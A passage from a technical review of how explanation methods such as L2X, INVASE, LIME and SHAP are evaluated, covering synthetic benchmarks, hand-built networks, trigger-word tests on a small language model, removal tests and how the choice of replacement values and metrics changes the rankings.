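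### Data generated from a formula

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on neural networks, so they could not read off the relevant features and controlled the data instead. Three of their four data sets have ten independent features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the probability of class 1 rises with a formula:

- **XOR:** X₁X₂. Neither feature says anything about the class by itself.
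- **Orange skin:** X₁² + X₂² + X₃² + X₄² − 4. The class depends on the distance from the centre.
- **Nonlinear additive:** −100 sin(2X₁) + 2|X₂| + X₃ + exp(−X₄).

In the fourth data set, called switch, X₁ is drawn from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3. The distribution it comes from determines whether the orange skin formula is applied to features 2 to 5 or the additive formula to features 6 to 9. Each input therefore has five true features, X₁ and the four features its formula uses.

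Chen and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on each data set. They explained each network with L2X, LIME, Kernel SHAP and three methods that work backwards through the network, including DeepLIFT. They set L2X's k to the number of true features. For each of 10,000 validation inputs, they ranked the features by importance and took the median rank of the true ones. The best possible median is 1.5 with two true features, 2.5 with four and 3 with five.

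L2X had the best ranks on the nonlinear additive and switch data and tied for first with SHAP and DeepLIFT on XOR. All the methods came close to the optimum on orange skin, where L2X and LIME varied least from input to input. L2X also explained 10,000 inputs faster than LIME and SHAP, even counting its training time.

The median does not reflect some errors. If a method ranks four of the five true features in the switch data first to fourth and the other one last, the median is still a perfect 3. The feature ranked last could be X₁, which does the switching. Jethani and colleagues later found that L2X and INVASE often leave out such features.

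*INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, uses a stricter score, made up of two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of the true features that a method selects, and the false-discovery rate is the share of its selected features that are irrelevant. The six data sets have 11 independent features, with 10,000 inputs for training and 10,000 for testing. Three use one formula each: a product of two features, a sum of squares, or an additive formula with a sine term. The other three combine these formulas in pairs. In those three, feature 11 is a control-flow feature, because its sign determines which formula applies and therefore which other features determine the output. The table gives the true-positive rate and then the false-discovery rate, both as percentages, as reprinted in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (Peng, Fang and Li, 2023).

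| Data set | INVASE | L2X | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 60.4 / 39.6 | 13.8 / 86.2 |
| Squares | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93.3 / 6.7 | 100 / 0 |
| Additive | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 90.9 / 9.1 | 98.1 / 1.9 |
| Product or squares | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 65.2 / 31.9 | 40.7 / 49.4 |
| Product or additive | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 62.9 / 33.7 | 41.1 / 50.6 |
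| Squares or additive | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 71.2 / 28.8 | 50.5 / 49.5 |

INVASE has the lowest false-discovery rate on every set, tied on the two easiest, and clearly leads on the three sets with a control-flow feature. On the set whose label depends on the product of two features, LIME scores below the 18% that picking two features at random would achieve. This is probably because each feature's effect reverses with the sign of the other, so it averages out when LIME fits a linear model over a wide neighbourhood.

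L2X comes last on the additive data set, although in the L2X paper it beat LIME and SHAP on a formula of the same shape. The two results can both be correct, because here the sine term has a coefficient of 10 instead of 100 and the score is different. But they don't support a general claim that L2X handles additive models better than LIME and SHAP.

INVASE also had an advantage on the two mixed sets in which the product is one of the alternatives. Inputs in these sets have either three or five true features, so any fixed k is wrong for some inputs. With k = 4, even a perfect ranking would average a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-discovery rate of 12.5%. Where every input has the same number of true features, the true-positive and false-discovery rates for L2X, SHAP and LIME add up to 100%, which means that each method selected exactly that number.

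Adding 89 more irrelevant features changes the order again. On the product, INVASE still finds every true feature, while L2X's true-positive rate drops to 6.1%, SHAP's to 4.4% and LIME's to zero. SHAP now finds more of the true features than L2X on four of the six sets. INVASE does worse when features are correlated. Peng and colleagues repeated the 100-feature test with neighbouring features correlated at 0.5, and INVASE's true-positive rate fell from 100% to 69.3% on the product and from 90.5% to 37.9% on the choice between squares and additive. They were promoting a competing selector designed for correlated features, so they had a reason to pick this test.

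### What the trained network learned

All of these scores compare an explanation with the formula behind the data, so they measure faithfulness to a network only if the network learned that formula. Chen and colleagues say the network's error rate makes this safe to assume. A low error rate shows that the network extracted the information in the true features, but the network may still have used other features, or used the true ones in different proportions from those the formula implies.

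*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) names this difficulty. If a network has not learned the intended features, a faithful explanation will score badly, and the researcher will wrongly blame the explanation. LIME's score of zero on the 100-feature product may be an example. LIME and SHAP can only explain a trained model, so they can't recover the product's two features if the model never learned to pick them out from the 98 irrelevant ones. INVASE learns from the labels, so its score doesn't depend on another model having learned the task.

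Benchmarks from 2026 still have this problem. For *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated three data sets, each with 20 features of which five or six matter, and trained a network on each. The scores below cover LIME and a version of SHAP for neural networks. Precision is the share of a method's top features that are among the true top features, and noise share is the share of total attribution given to irrelevant features.

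| Data set | LIME precision | SHAP precision | LIME noise share | SHAP noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.915 | 0.801 | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.423 | 0.515 | 0.619 | 0.409 |
| Interactions | 0.367 | 0.478 | 0.629 | 0.496 |

LIME does well where the formula is linear and poorly elsewhere. On the sparse data and the interactions, it does only somewhat better than spreading the attribution evenly over all the features, which would give noise shares of 0.75 and 0.70 respectively.

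Katakam scores only the inputs that the network classified correctly, reasoning that it may have used other features when it was wrong. This helps, but a correct answer can also rest partly on irrelevant features. Katakam had added noise to the training labels, and the networks still reached 100% accuracy on them, compared with about 84 or 85% on new data for the two nonlinear sets. A network that has memorised random errors has probably used irrelevant features to tell those examples apart. Part of the noise share may therefore accurately reflect the network's use of those features.

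The reference scores also depend on a particular definition of importance. Katakam multiplies the slope of the formula at the input by the feature's distance from its average. For a term x² with x = 0.5 and an average x of 0, this gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The Shapley value, measured against the average of x² over the data, is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Exact Shapley values would therefore be penalized. The method that Katakam proposes, which came first on most of the measures, also multiplies a slope by a distance.

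Image benchmarks rely on the same premise. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds and concludes from test accuracy of around 99% that the networks classify by the shapes. This conclusion is more convincing than it would be from accuracy alone, because the backgrounds carry no information about the class. But a network could recognise a triangle from one corner, and an explanation that correctly marked only that corner would lose points.

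One remedy is to check the network before scoring any explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers plant words in the training data as shortcuts to the label. The researchers first verify that the trained model uses these words, then test whether an explanation method ranks them near the top.

### A network with words it did not use

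Camburu and colleagues wanted the same certainty for a network trained on an ordinary task. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?* they used three models that predict beer ratings from written reviews, one each for appearance, aroma and palate. The reviews came from a collection of about 100,000, and the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In each model, a generator selects some of the words in a review, and an encoder predicts the rating from those words alone.

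An unselected word never reaches the encoder, but it can still influence which words the generator selects. Suppose the generator selects only "very" when a review contains "very good", and the encoder has learned to output a rating of 1 for "very". The word "good" then affected the prediction although the encoder never received it. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake, and it is a form of encoding. To exclude it, they ran the model again on the selected words alone and kept a review only if the generator selected all of them a second time. In the example, the generator selects nothing when it receives only "very", so the review is excluded. For every review that remains, deleting all the unselected words leaves the prediction unchanged. This proves that those words are dispensable together, but not that each one is irrelevant, since two unselected words whose effects cancelled would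 also pass.

The generator also selects some irrelevant words, such as "the", because training favoured unbroken phrases. Camburu and colleagues counted a selected word as clearly relevant only if removing it changed the encoder's rating by at least 0.1, and they discarded reviews with no such word. Most of the remaining reviews had one or two clearly relevant words. The two filters together kept about 23% of the reviews for appearance, 12% for aroma and 20% for palate.

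An explanation is then definitely wrong if it ranks an unselected word above a clearly relevant one. The table gives the percentage of reviews with such an error, and the percentage with the worst kind, where the model did not use the top-ranked word.

| Mistake | Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused word ranked first | LIME | 4.24 | 14.79 | 2.92 |
| | SHAP | 4.74 | 4.24 | 2.65 |
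| | L2X | 6.58 | 12.95 | 12.77 |
| Unused word above a relevant one | LIME | 24.39 | 32.08 | 13.93 |
| | SHAP | 16.81 | 13.53 | 9.20 |
| | L2X | 28.85 | 31.61 | 29.83 |

SHAP made fewer mistakes than L2X in every comparison. LIME did better than L2X on appearance and palate and slightly worse on aroma. These results reverse most of those on generated data, even though this test suits L2X better in principle. Some of the mistakes recorded for LIME and SHAP may come from a difference in how importance is defined, because an additive explanation can correctly credit a word that the generator did not select but would have selected if another word were removed.

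Camburu and colleagues suspect that L2X's results suffered because k, the number of features to select, must be set in advance. L2X had the true k on the generated data, but here they set k to the average number of words that human annotators had highlighted, which was 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate. The generator selected about 17, 11 and 9 words. Nobody knows the right k for a real model, so this test fairly represents how L2X works in practice.

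In one of the palate reviews, the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous". L2X left it out of its top 13 and put "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first. A person who judged explanations by how sensible they looked could well have accepted this one.

Camburu and colleagues present the experiment as a test that a good method must pass, not as a full measure of faithfulness. It catches only mistakes that they can prove. It does not check the order of the other selected words, some of which may matter more than the clearly relevant ones.

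### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks directly instead of training them, so that each network computes a chosen rule exactly. They paired each network with a generator of suitable data. The idea comes from software unit tests, which check one function at a time. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a numerical one, just as taking a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In a third, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical one. Others compute a logical AND or OR.

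The scores below are mean squared errors against the reference attributions, averaged over five trials, so lower is better. LIME here uses plain linear regression. Shapley sampling also estimates Shapley values, by adding features in random orders and averaging the changes in the output.

| Rule | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cancelling features | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
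| Changing weights | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| AND | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| OR | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the larger errors to LIME and Kernel SHAP fitting linear models to nonlinear networks. This can't fully explain Kernel SHAP's error, because its regression gives exact Shapley values even for a nonlinear model if it covers every subset of features. Shapley sampling estimates the same values, and its error on AND and OR is about 35 times smaller. The more likely cause is that Kernel SHAP queried the network on too few altered copies of each input. The number of copies can differ widely within one comparison. In their image experiments, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 25 copies per input for Kernel SHAP and 1,500 for LIME.

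Because the networks are known exactly, a bad score can also reveal a fault in the software. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had almost none. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that a widely used code library applied in the wrong place. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero.

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The errors mostly rose. On the cancelling features, for example, LIME's error rose from 0.179 to 0.253 and Kernel SHAP's from 0.470 to 0.574. They expected this, since a trained network may not follow the rule exactly. The increase shows roughly how much of an error on generated data may come from the network.

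*ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the network with an even simpler model, a function that returns the proportion of an object's pixels left visible. The paper first ran the experiment on a real image classifier, but acknowledged that the classifier might recognise an object from a few details. Repeating the experiment with the function makes the correct attribution certain, though the paper concedes that this model is less realistic.

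Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a trained network and measure directly how much it relies on each feature. They start from FunnyBirds, an existing set of artificial images of birds made up of a beak, eyes, feet, wings, tail and body. They define a part's importance as the drop in the network's output when the part is removed and the background behind it shows through. The FunnyBirds training images already include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce an unfamiliar kind of image, as it usually does with photographs. They also extended the method to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. Their time-series classifier was not very accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63, but this does not invalidate the test, because the reference answer describes what the network does, not what it should have learned.

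This solves the blame problem, but the correct answer now depends on one definition of importance. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to recognise a bird, that definition gives both an importance of zero, and the benchmark would count their nonzero Shapley values as errors.

### From small models to large ones

If a method fails on a ten-feature network with a known rule, it has a fault, or at least the wrong settings, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on a harder model. A good score is much weaker evidence of how the method will perform on large models. Camburu and colleagues argue that artificial tasks may lead networks to learn simpler functions than real tasks require, which would make the networks easier to explain. Lee and colleagues accept that performance on their hand-built networks may not match performance in the real world.

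Increasing the number of features is enough to change the results. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) used models that are sums of known terms, so the correct contribution of each term is known for any number of features. SHAP came closest to the correct contributions, often by several orders of magnitude, and LIME was generally poor. But every method's errors grew as the models gained features and as interactions became more numerous and involved more features. Going from 11 to 100 features in the INVASE data had a similar effect and also changed the ranking of L2X and SHAP.

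There is less evidence for trained selectors. The tests by Lee and colleagues, Katakam, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues include LIME and SHAP but neither L2X nor INVASE. The selectors' best results therefore come from generated data, where the reference answer is the set of features in the generating formula rather than those a trained network uses. Among the tests discussed here, only the beer-review experiment includes a selector and has a reference answer for a trained network, and L2X did worse than SHAP in it.

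Lee and colleagues also ran a known-answer test on a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, to reply with one fixed token whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger word. The trigger should then receive all the attribution. They also made a second version that responds to the trigger more reliably but has lost more of its other abilities. The table shows the share of attribution that fell on the trigger.

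| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |

The methods rank in the same order on both versions, which is some reason to trust the ranking. But the scores differ greatly between the versions, even though both were fine-tuned for the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues trained this behaviour into the model rather than building it by hand, so they know what the model should do but not how it does it. The low scores on the first version may therefore reflect poor explanations, or a model that also responds to other words in the prompt.

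## Tests that remove or keep the chosen features

When researchers have no known answer to check an explanation against, they usually run a removal test. An explanation method ranks the features of an input. The tester then replaces the highest-ranked features with a substitute value, or keeps those features and replaces all the others. The tester runs the target model, without retraining it, on the altered input and records the probability it still gives to the class it originally predicted. The method's score is the average of this probability over many inputs.

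### One ranking and several scores

Suppose a classifier gives a four-word review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explanation ranks the words. The table shows this probability when the tester removes the top-ranked words and when only those words are kept.

| Number of top words | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Kept | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

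Post-hoc accuracy, which Chen and colleagues introduced with L2X, is the share of inputs for which the target model gives its original answer from the selected features alone. With two words kept, the probability of "positive" is 0.85, so the review counts as a match, as it would at 0.51. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness instead measure changes in the probability. For the top two words, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50.

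Deletion and insertion use the whole row instead of one column. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed them for images in *RISE* (2018). Deletion removes features from the most to the least important and takes the area under the curve of the model's probability, which amounts to the curve's average height. Here the average over the four removals is 0.45. Lower is better, because a good ranking makes the probability fall early. Insertion starts with every feature hidden and restores them in the same order. Its average here is 0.85, and higher is better. The procedure grew out of an earlier test called pixel-flipping, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes as removing pixels in order of relevance while monitoring the network's output.

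These measures overlap. Averaged over the same four removals, comprehensiveness is the original prediction minus the average prediction after removal (0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45), so it ranks explanations exactly as deletion does. Averaged sufficiency and insertion are related in the same way. In practice, results differ because testers choose different steps and replacement values. For example, they often black out pixels in image benchmarks but usually delete words in text benchmarks.

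A curve also needs a full ranking of the features, which a selection does not provide. The weights L2X uses to select features can provide one, but L2X trains for a single k, so only one point on the curve matches its training task. Post-hoc accuracy, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all score a selection without a ranking.

### L2X with ten words of a review

Chen and colleagues measured L2X's post-hoc accuracy on three binary classification networks. Two classified film reviews from a collection of 50,000, averaging 231 words each. The third distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s.

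| Target model | What L2X kept | Post-hoc accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, read word by word | 10 words | 90.8% |
| Film reviews, read sentence by sentence | 1 sentence | 84.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 4 of 49 image patches | 95.8% |

The paper's running text gives 84.4% for the single sentence, but this may be a copying error, because 84.4% is also the share of reviews for which people shown only the ten words agreed with the model.

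The figures show that L2X can find a small part of an input from which the target model usually gives the same answer as it does from the whole input. Chen and colleagues report post-hoc accuracy only for L2X, not for LIME, SHAP or randomly chosen words, so the figures do not show whether L2X does better than any of them. With two classes, guessing would match the model half the time, but ten random words might do considerably better, since film reviewers tend to express their verdict more than once.

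The choice of replacement value may also have helped L2X. Chen and colleagues filled the hidden positions with zeros, as L2X does when it trains its predictor. The first network's training data also contained zeros, because the researchers padded shorter reviews to 400 words, but those zeros formed a block of padding rather than gaps of varying length between ten scattered words.

### LIME on the ERASER benchmark

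DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER from seven text data sets in which people had highlighted the evidence for each answer. ERASER uses the highlights to test plausibility, and uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness to test faithfulness. It averages each of the last two measures over five cuts, from the top 1 to the top 50 per cent of the words. This gives most weight to the highest-ranked words, because a word in the top 1 per cent affects all five cuts. The order of the words in the bottom half has no effect.

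They scored LIME, the model's gradients, its attention weights (which set how much the model draws on each word) and random rankings. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of the seven data sets. The table compares LIME with the random rankings on the five data sets where the target model used BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Data set | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random |
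|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC (questions on a passage) | 0.213 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

On the other two data sets, the target models were poor classifiers, and LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.006 and 0.028. A low score can therefore result from a poor target model as well as from a poor explanation.

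The negative sufficiency on MultiRC means that the model was more confident with LIME's words alone than with the full text. Because lower is better, the benchmark treats this as better than zero, even though the model's output on the shortened text differs from its output on the full text. PGU, one of the eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues rewrote in a common form, avoids this problem. It alters the features outside the top-ranked set and penalises any change in the model's score, up or down.

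ERASER does not compare LIME with trained selectors on faithfulness. For its select-then-predict models, which DeYoung and colleagues assumed were already faithful, it measures only agreement with human highlights. ERASER also leaves out SHAP, but *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies ERASER's two faithfulness measures to both LIME and Kernel SHAP. That paper studies how removing attention layers from a language model affects explanations. It averages every result over three random seeds because both methods randomly sample altered copies of the input.

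### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out, or a review reduced to ten words, is usually out of distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. When the probability falls, the cause may be the loss of information the model relied on, or it may be the unusual input itself. The score alone does not distinguish between these causes.

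*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masking as a control when testing attribution methods with pixel-flipping. It concluded that the score falls both because the removed pixels held information and because an image full of isolated holes looks unnatural. An attribution method could therefore score better by scattering its top pixels so that the image breaks up quickly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* describes a related problem with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients between a blank input and the real one. Its first removals produced by far the steepest fall, but the curve then flattened. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that mislead a network.

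In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how unfamiliar the altered images become. At each step, they took the distance from the network's internal representation of the image to the nearest representation of a training image. By this measure, about 80% of the insertion score came, on average, from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

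The difference comes from where each test starts. Deletion starts with the real image, when the probability is at its highest, so the first few steps account for much of the area under the curve. Insertion starts with a blank image and passes through many fragments before anything recognisable appears. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux prefer deletion for this reason in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). They also found that concentrated maps do better on deletion, while maps that spread importance more widely do better on insertion because they also restore secondary evidence. Their method scored best on deletion, and RISE did well on insertion.

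The same conflict appears in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021). These are some of its average scores on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.051 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |

LIME scores better than DeepLIFT on insertion but worse on deletion. XRAI, which scores regions of an image instead of single pixels, ranks second on insertion and last on deletion. Scores also vary widely from image to image (the standard deviation of LIME's insertion score is 0.25), so small differences between averages are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

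Retraining the model on cut-down inputs would make them familiar, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining.

### What goes in the gap

Picard and colleagues also tested whether the replacement value affects which attribution method scores best. They used more than 15 methods to explain the predictions of ResNet50, an image classifier, on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They then repeated the tests with 11 replacement values, which included single colours (such as black or the data set's average colour), random noise, shuffled pixels and images with part of their frequency content scrambled. The deletion rankings changed markedly with the replacement value, while the insertion rankings were much more stable. Picard and colleagues think insertion is more stable because it starts from an out-of-distribution image. Whatever that image looks like, the methods that do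 best are those that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps. If so, the stability is not a reason to prefer insertion.

The rankings can change even for a linear model that is fully known. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and let the input be (1, 2), so the output is 5. If we replace a removed feature with zero, removing x₁ lowers the output to 2, while removing x₂ lowers it only to 3. Ranking x₁ first therefore gives the best deletion score. In general, when removed features are replaced with zero, the best order ranks them by w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, largest first, where w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of feature i.

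The tester could instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. The noise averages 0.5, so disturbing x₁ raises the output by 1.5 on average and disturbing x₂ raises it by 0.5. Ranking x₂ first now gives the lowest deletion score. The best order depends only on the weights, not on the feature values. Picard and colleagues also conclude that only the weights matter, but they state that the largest should come first. Under their formula, the smallest should come first, because this noise is positive on average.

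The same effect applies to Shapley values, as in the LendingClub test, where averages were both SHAP's baseline and the replacement values. When both are zero, the Shapley values of a linear model equal w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>, so no method can beat them on deletion. A test that uses the same replacement values as one of the methods therefore gives that method an advantage. The method may keep this advantage on nonlinear networks, but it is not guaranteed to score best there.

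A replacement value that looks neutral to a person, such as black or grey, may not be neutral to a network. Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50 images made up entirely of a replacement value, and for most of these values it confidently predicted some class. They also found a trade-off among the existing values, because those that removed information most effectively also pushed the image furthest from the training data.

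Filling the gap with realistic content creates a different problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a faithful explanation marks the snow. A generative model that fills in the missing region will probably paint more snow, so the prediction stays the same and the faithful explanation gets a bad deletion score. The dispute over conditional expectations raises the same issue, because the generator uses the rest of the image to restore what the tester removed. Choosing between black pixels and realistic filling requires deciding whether to penalise an explanation when the remaining input implies the missing part.

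Two proposed repairs have had limited success. The first subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, in the hope that the effects of the replacement value cancel. It appeared stable in earlier work, but Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 replacement values and 12 attribution methods and found that its rankings still changed. They propose the second repair, which uses an image computed to make the input to the network's last layer zero. This image removes information while staying closer to the training data than the alternatives do. It is a better replacement value, but that is not evidence that the resulting ranking of methods is correct, and each network needs its own image.

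Text involves a smaller version of the same choice, between deleting a word and replacing it with a mask symbol. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tried both on the model Tev1-0.8B, using 100 inputs. On e-SNLI, Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.658 with deletion and 0.584 with the mask symbol. With both treatments, LIME and the two versions of SHAP tested still scored better than random rankings and a method that removes one word at a time.

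### LIME and Kernel SHAP in 2026

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 data sets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the prediction. For each data set, they trained a logistic regression and two kinds of decision forest, then explained up to five rows per class, using the same rows for every method.

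Pereira and colleagues measured faithfulness in two ways. Faithfulness Estimate is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in the prediction when features are perturbed. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Selectivity, like deletion, replaces features in order of importance, and lower is better. They sorted the models into ten groups by predictive performance. The table gives the range of the group averages for rows that all three models classified correctly. The paper prints Faithfulness Estimate with its sign reversed, and the table restores the original sign.

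| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.082 to 0.284 | 0.299 to 0.632 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.276 to 0.566 | 0.291 to 0.634 |
| Feature ablation | 0.809 to 0.944 | 0.280 to 0.635 |

Kernel SHAP beats LIME on Faithfulness Estimate in all ten groups. LIME does better on Selectivity in eight of the ten, though the gap never exceeds 0.033. The explanations, models and rows are the same for both measures, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of measure.

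Neither column shows which method is more faithful. Feature ablation's lead on Faithfulness Estimate is suspicious because the method and the measure perturb features in much the same way, as Pereira and colleagues point out. The near-tie on Selectivity is hard to interpret without a random ranking for comparison. It could mean that all three methods order the features equally well, or that the measure cannot distinguish a good order from a bad one.

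LIME's weak result also depends on its settings. Pereira and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP 200 altered copies of each row, whereas the paper that introduced LIME used thousands. Their data sets have 93 features on average, and one has 1,776. With fewer copies than features, the regression cannot determine the weights from the data alone. Pereira and colleagues suspect a different setting caused the weak result: the width of LIME's neighbourhood, which they set very narrow.

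LIME did slightly better than SHAP in other results from the same year. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined groups of models that predict about equally well and used a rank correlation to score their explanations. LIME scored 0.711 and SHAP 0.626 on Californian house prices, while on wine quality LIME scored 0.313 and SHAP 0.290. Random attributions would score about zero. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, LIME beat Kernel SHAP on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in a medical triage task. None of these comparisons includes L2X or INVASE.

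The disagreement also appears outside constructed examples such as the four-feature model of Shanklin and colleagues. They cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychometrics to several faithfulness measures for image explanations and found that the measures do not capture the same thing. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. If a paper reports only one measure with one replacement value, readers cannot tell whether a different measure or value would change which method ranks first.

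### The same predictions with different scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness are valid measures in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They compared ordinary text classifiers with altered versions that had the same predictions and explanations for complete texts but different predictions for shortened ones. If the two measures describe how faithful those explanations are, the scores should not have differed much between the ordinary and altered classifiers.

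On ERASER's film reviews, with the top 10 per cent of words as the explanation, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.38 on the unaltered model to 0.82 on the altered one. Random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original score. The classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4.

The table shows the results for film reviews. Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so their sufficiency scores are negated here to make lower values better.

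| Explanation | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The paper prints the same random scores for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The finding does not depend on that row, because on three other data sets random highlights began with a comprehensiveness of 0.10 or less and ended at 0.65 or more, with the predictions almost unchanged.

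Sufficiency changed less because it had less room to improve. On film reviews, the unaltered model's average confidence in its original answer was 85.8% when given only the highlighted words and 77.7% when given only the other words. Reviews evidently contain enough repetition for either part to support the prediction. If the random row is right, keeping only a random tenth of the words lowered confidence by 0.06, less than keeping the words chosen by attention or Integrated Gradients did. The lack of a random control in the L2X experiment is therefore more serious, although L2X kept a smaller share of each review.

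Users want to know which words led the model to its prediction for the complete review, and random highlights do not identify those words in either classifier. A defender of comprehensiveness could object that the altered classifier is a different model, and that its high score accurately reflects how its confidence collapses when words are removed. That is true for cut-down texts, but anyone who cares only about complete texts that both classifiers predict identically has no reason to rate the same explanation at 0.01 for one and 0.65 for the other.

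Another reply is that a metric open to gaming can still be informative when nobody games it. A school can learn something about its pupils from exam results even though pupils could cheat. Hsia and colleagues answer that benchmarks are meant to attract efforts to raise the score, and that if those efforts can succeed without producing better explanations, the benchmark will not guide research well. That answer concerns benchmarks as targets and leaves open whether the scores are informative for an auditor who has an ordinary model and wants to know which explanation to trust.

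The results on ordinary models partly support the reply. LIME beat random rankings on comprehensiveness on all seven ERASER data sets. LIME and SHAP also still beat random rankings on Tev1-0.8B when the test used the mask symbol instead of deletion, and both scored well above zero on house prices and wine quality. A removal test can therefore detect an explanation that has little connection with the model, if the tester includes a random control.

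The evidence on replacement values counts against the reply when the choice is between serious methods. Picard and colleagues tested a ResNet50 that nobody had tampered with, and changing the replacement value was enough to reorder the attribution methods on deletion. Pereira and colleagues also used ordinary models, and the order of LIME and Kernel SHAP depended on which of two measures they used. Every tester has to choose a replacement value and a measure, and there is no agreed rule for choosing either. A dishonest tester can therefore try several and publish the most favourable result without altering the model or the explanations.

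## How a selection can give away the prediction

A trained selector comes with a score of its own, the accuracy of the predictor that trains alongside it. This score needs no separate removal test, and it is tempting to read it as evidence that the selections are good. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The predictor receives only the selected features.
2. It predicts the output accurately.
3. The values of the selected features must therefore be enough to determine the output.

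The argument for select-then-predict text classifiers uses the same reasoning. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes their advantage as "certification of exclusion" for the unselected words.

The first step is not quite true. Replacement values fill the places of the unselected features, so the predictor also receives the pattern of gaps. The selector produces that pattern after processing the complete input, so the pattern can carry information about the hidden features or the output itself. Hiding the positions from the predictor would not be a good remedy, because a value often means nothing without its position. Puli and colleagues point out that 110 can be a healthy heart rate, but a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

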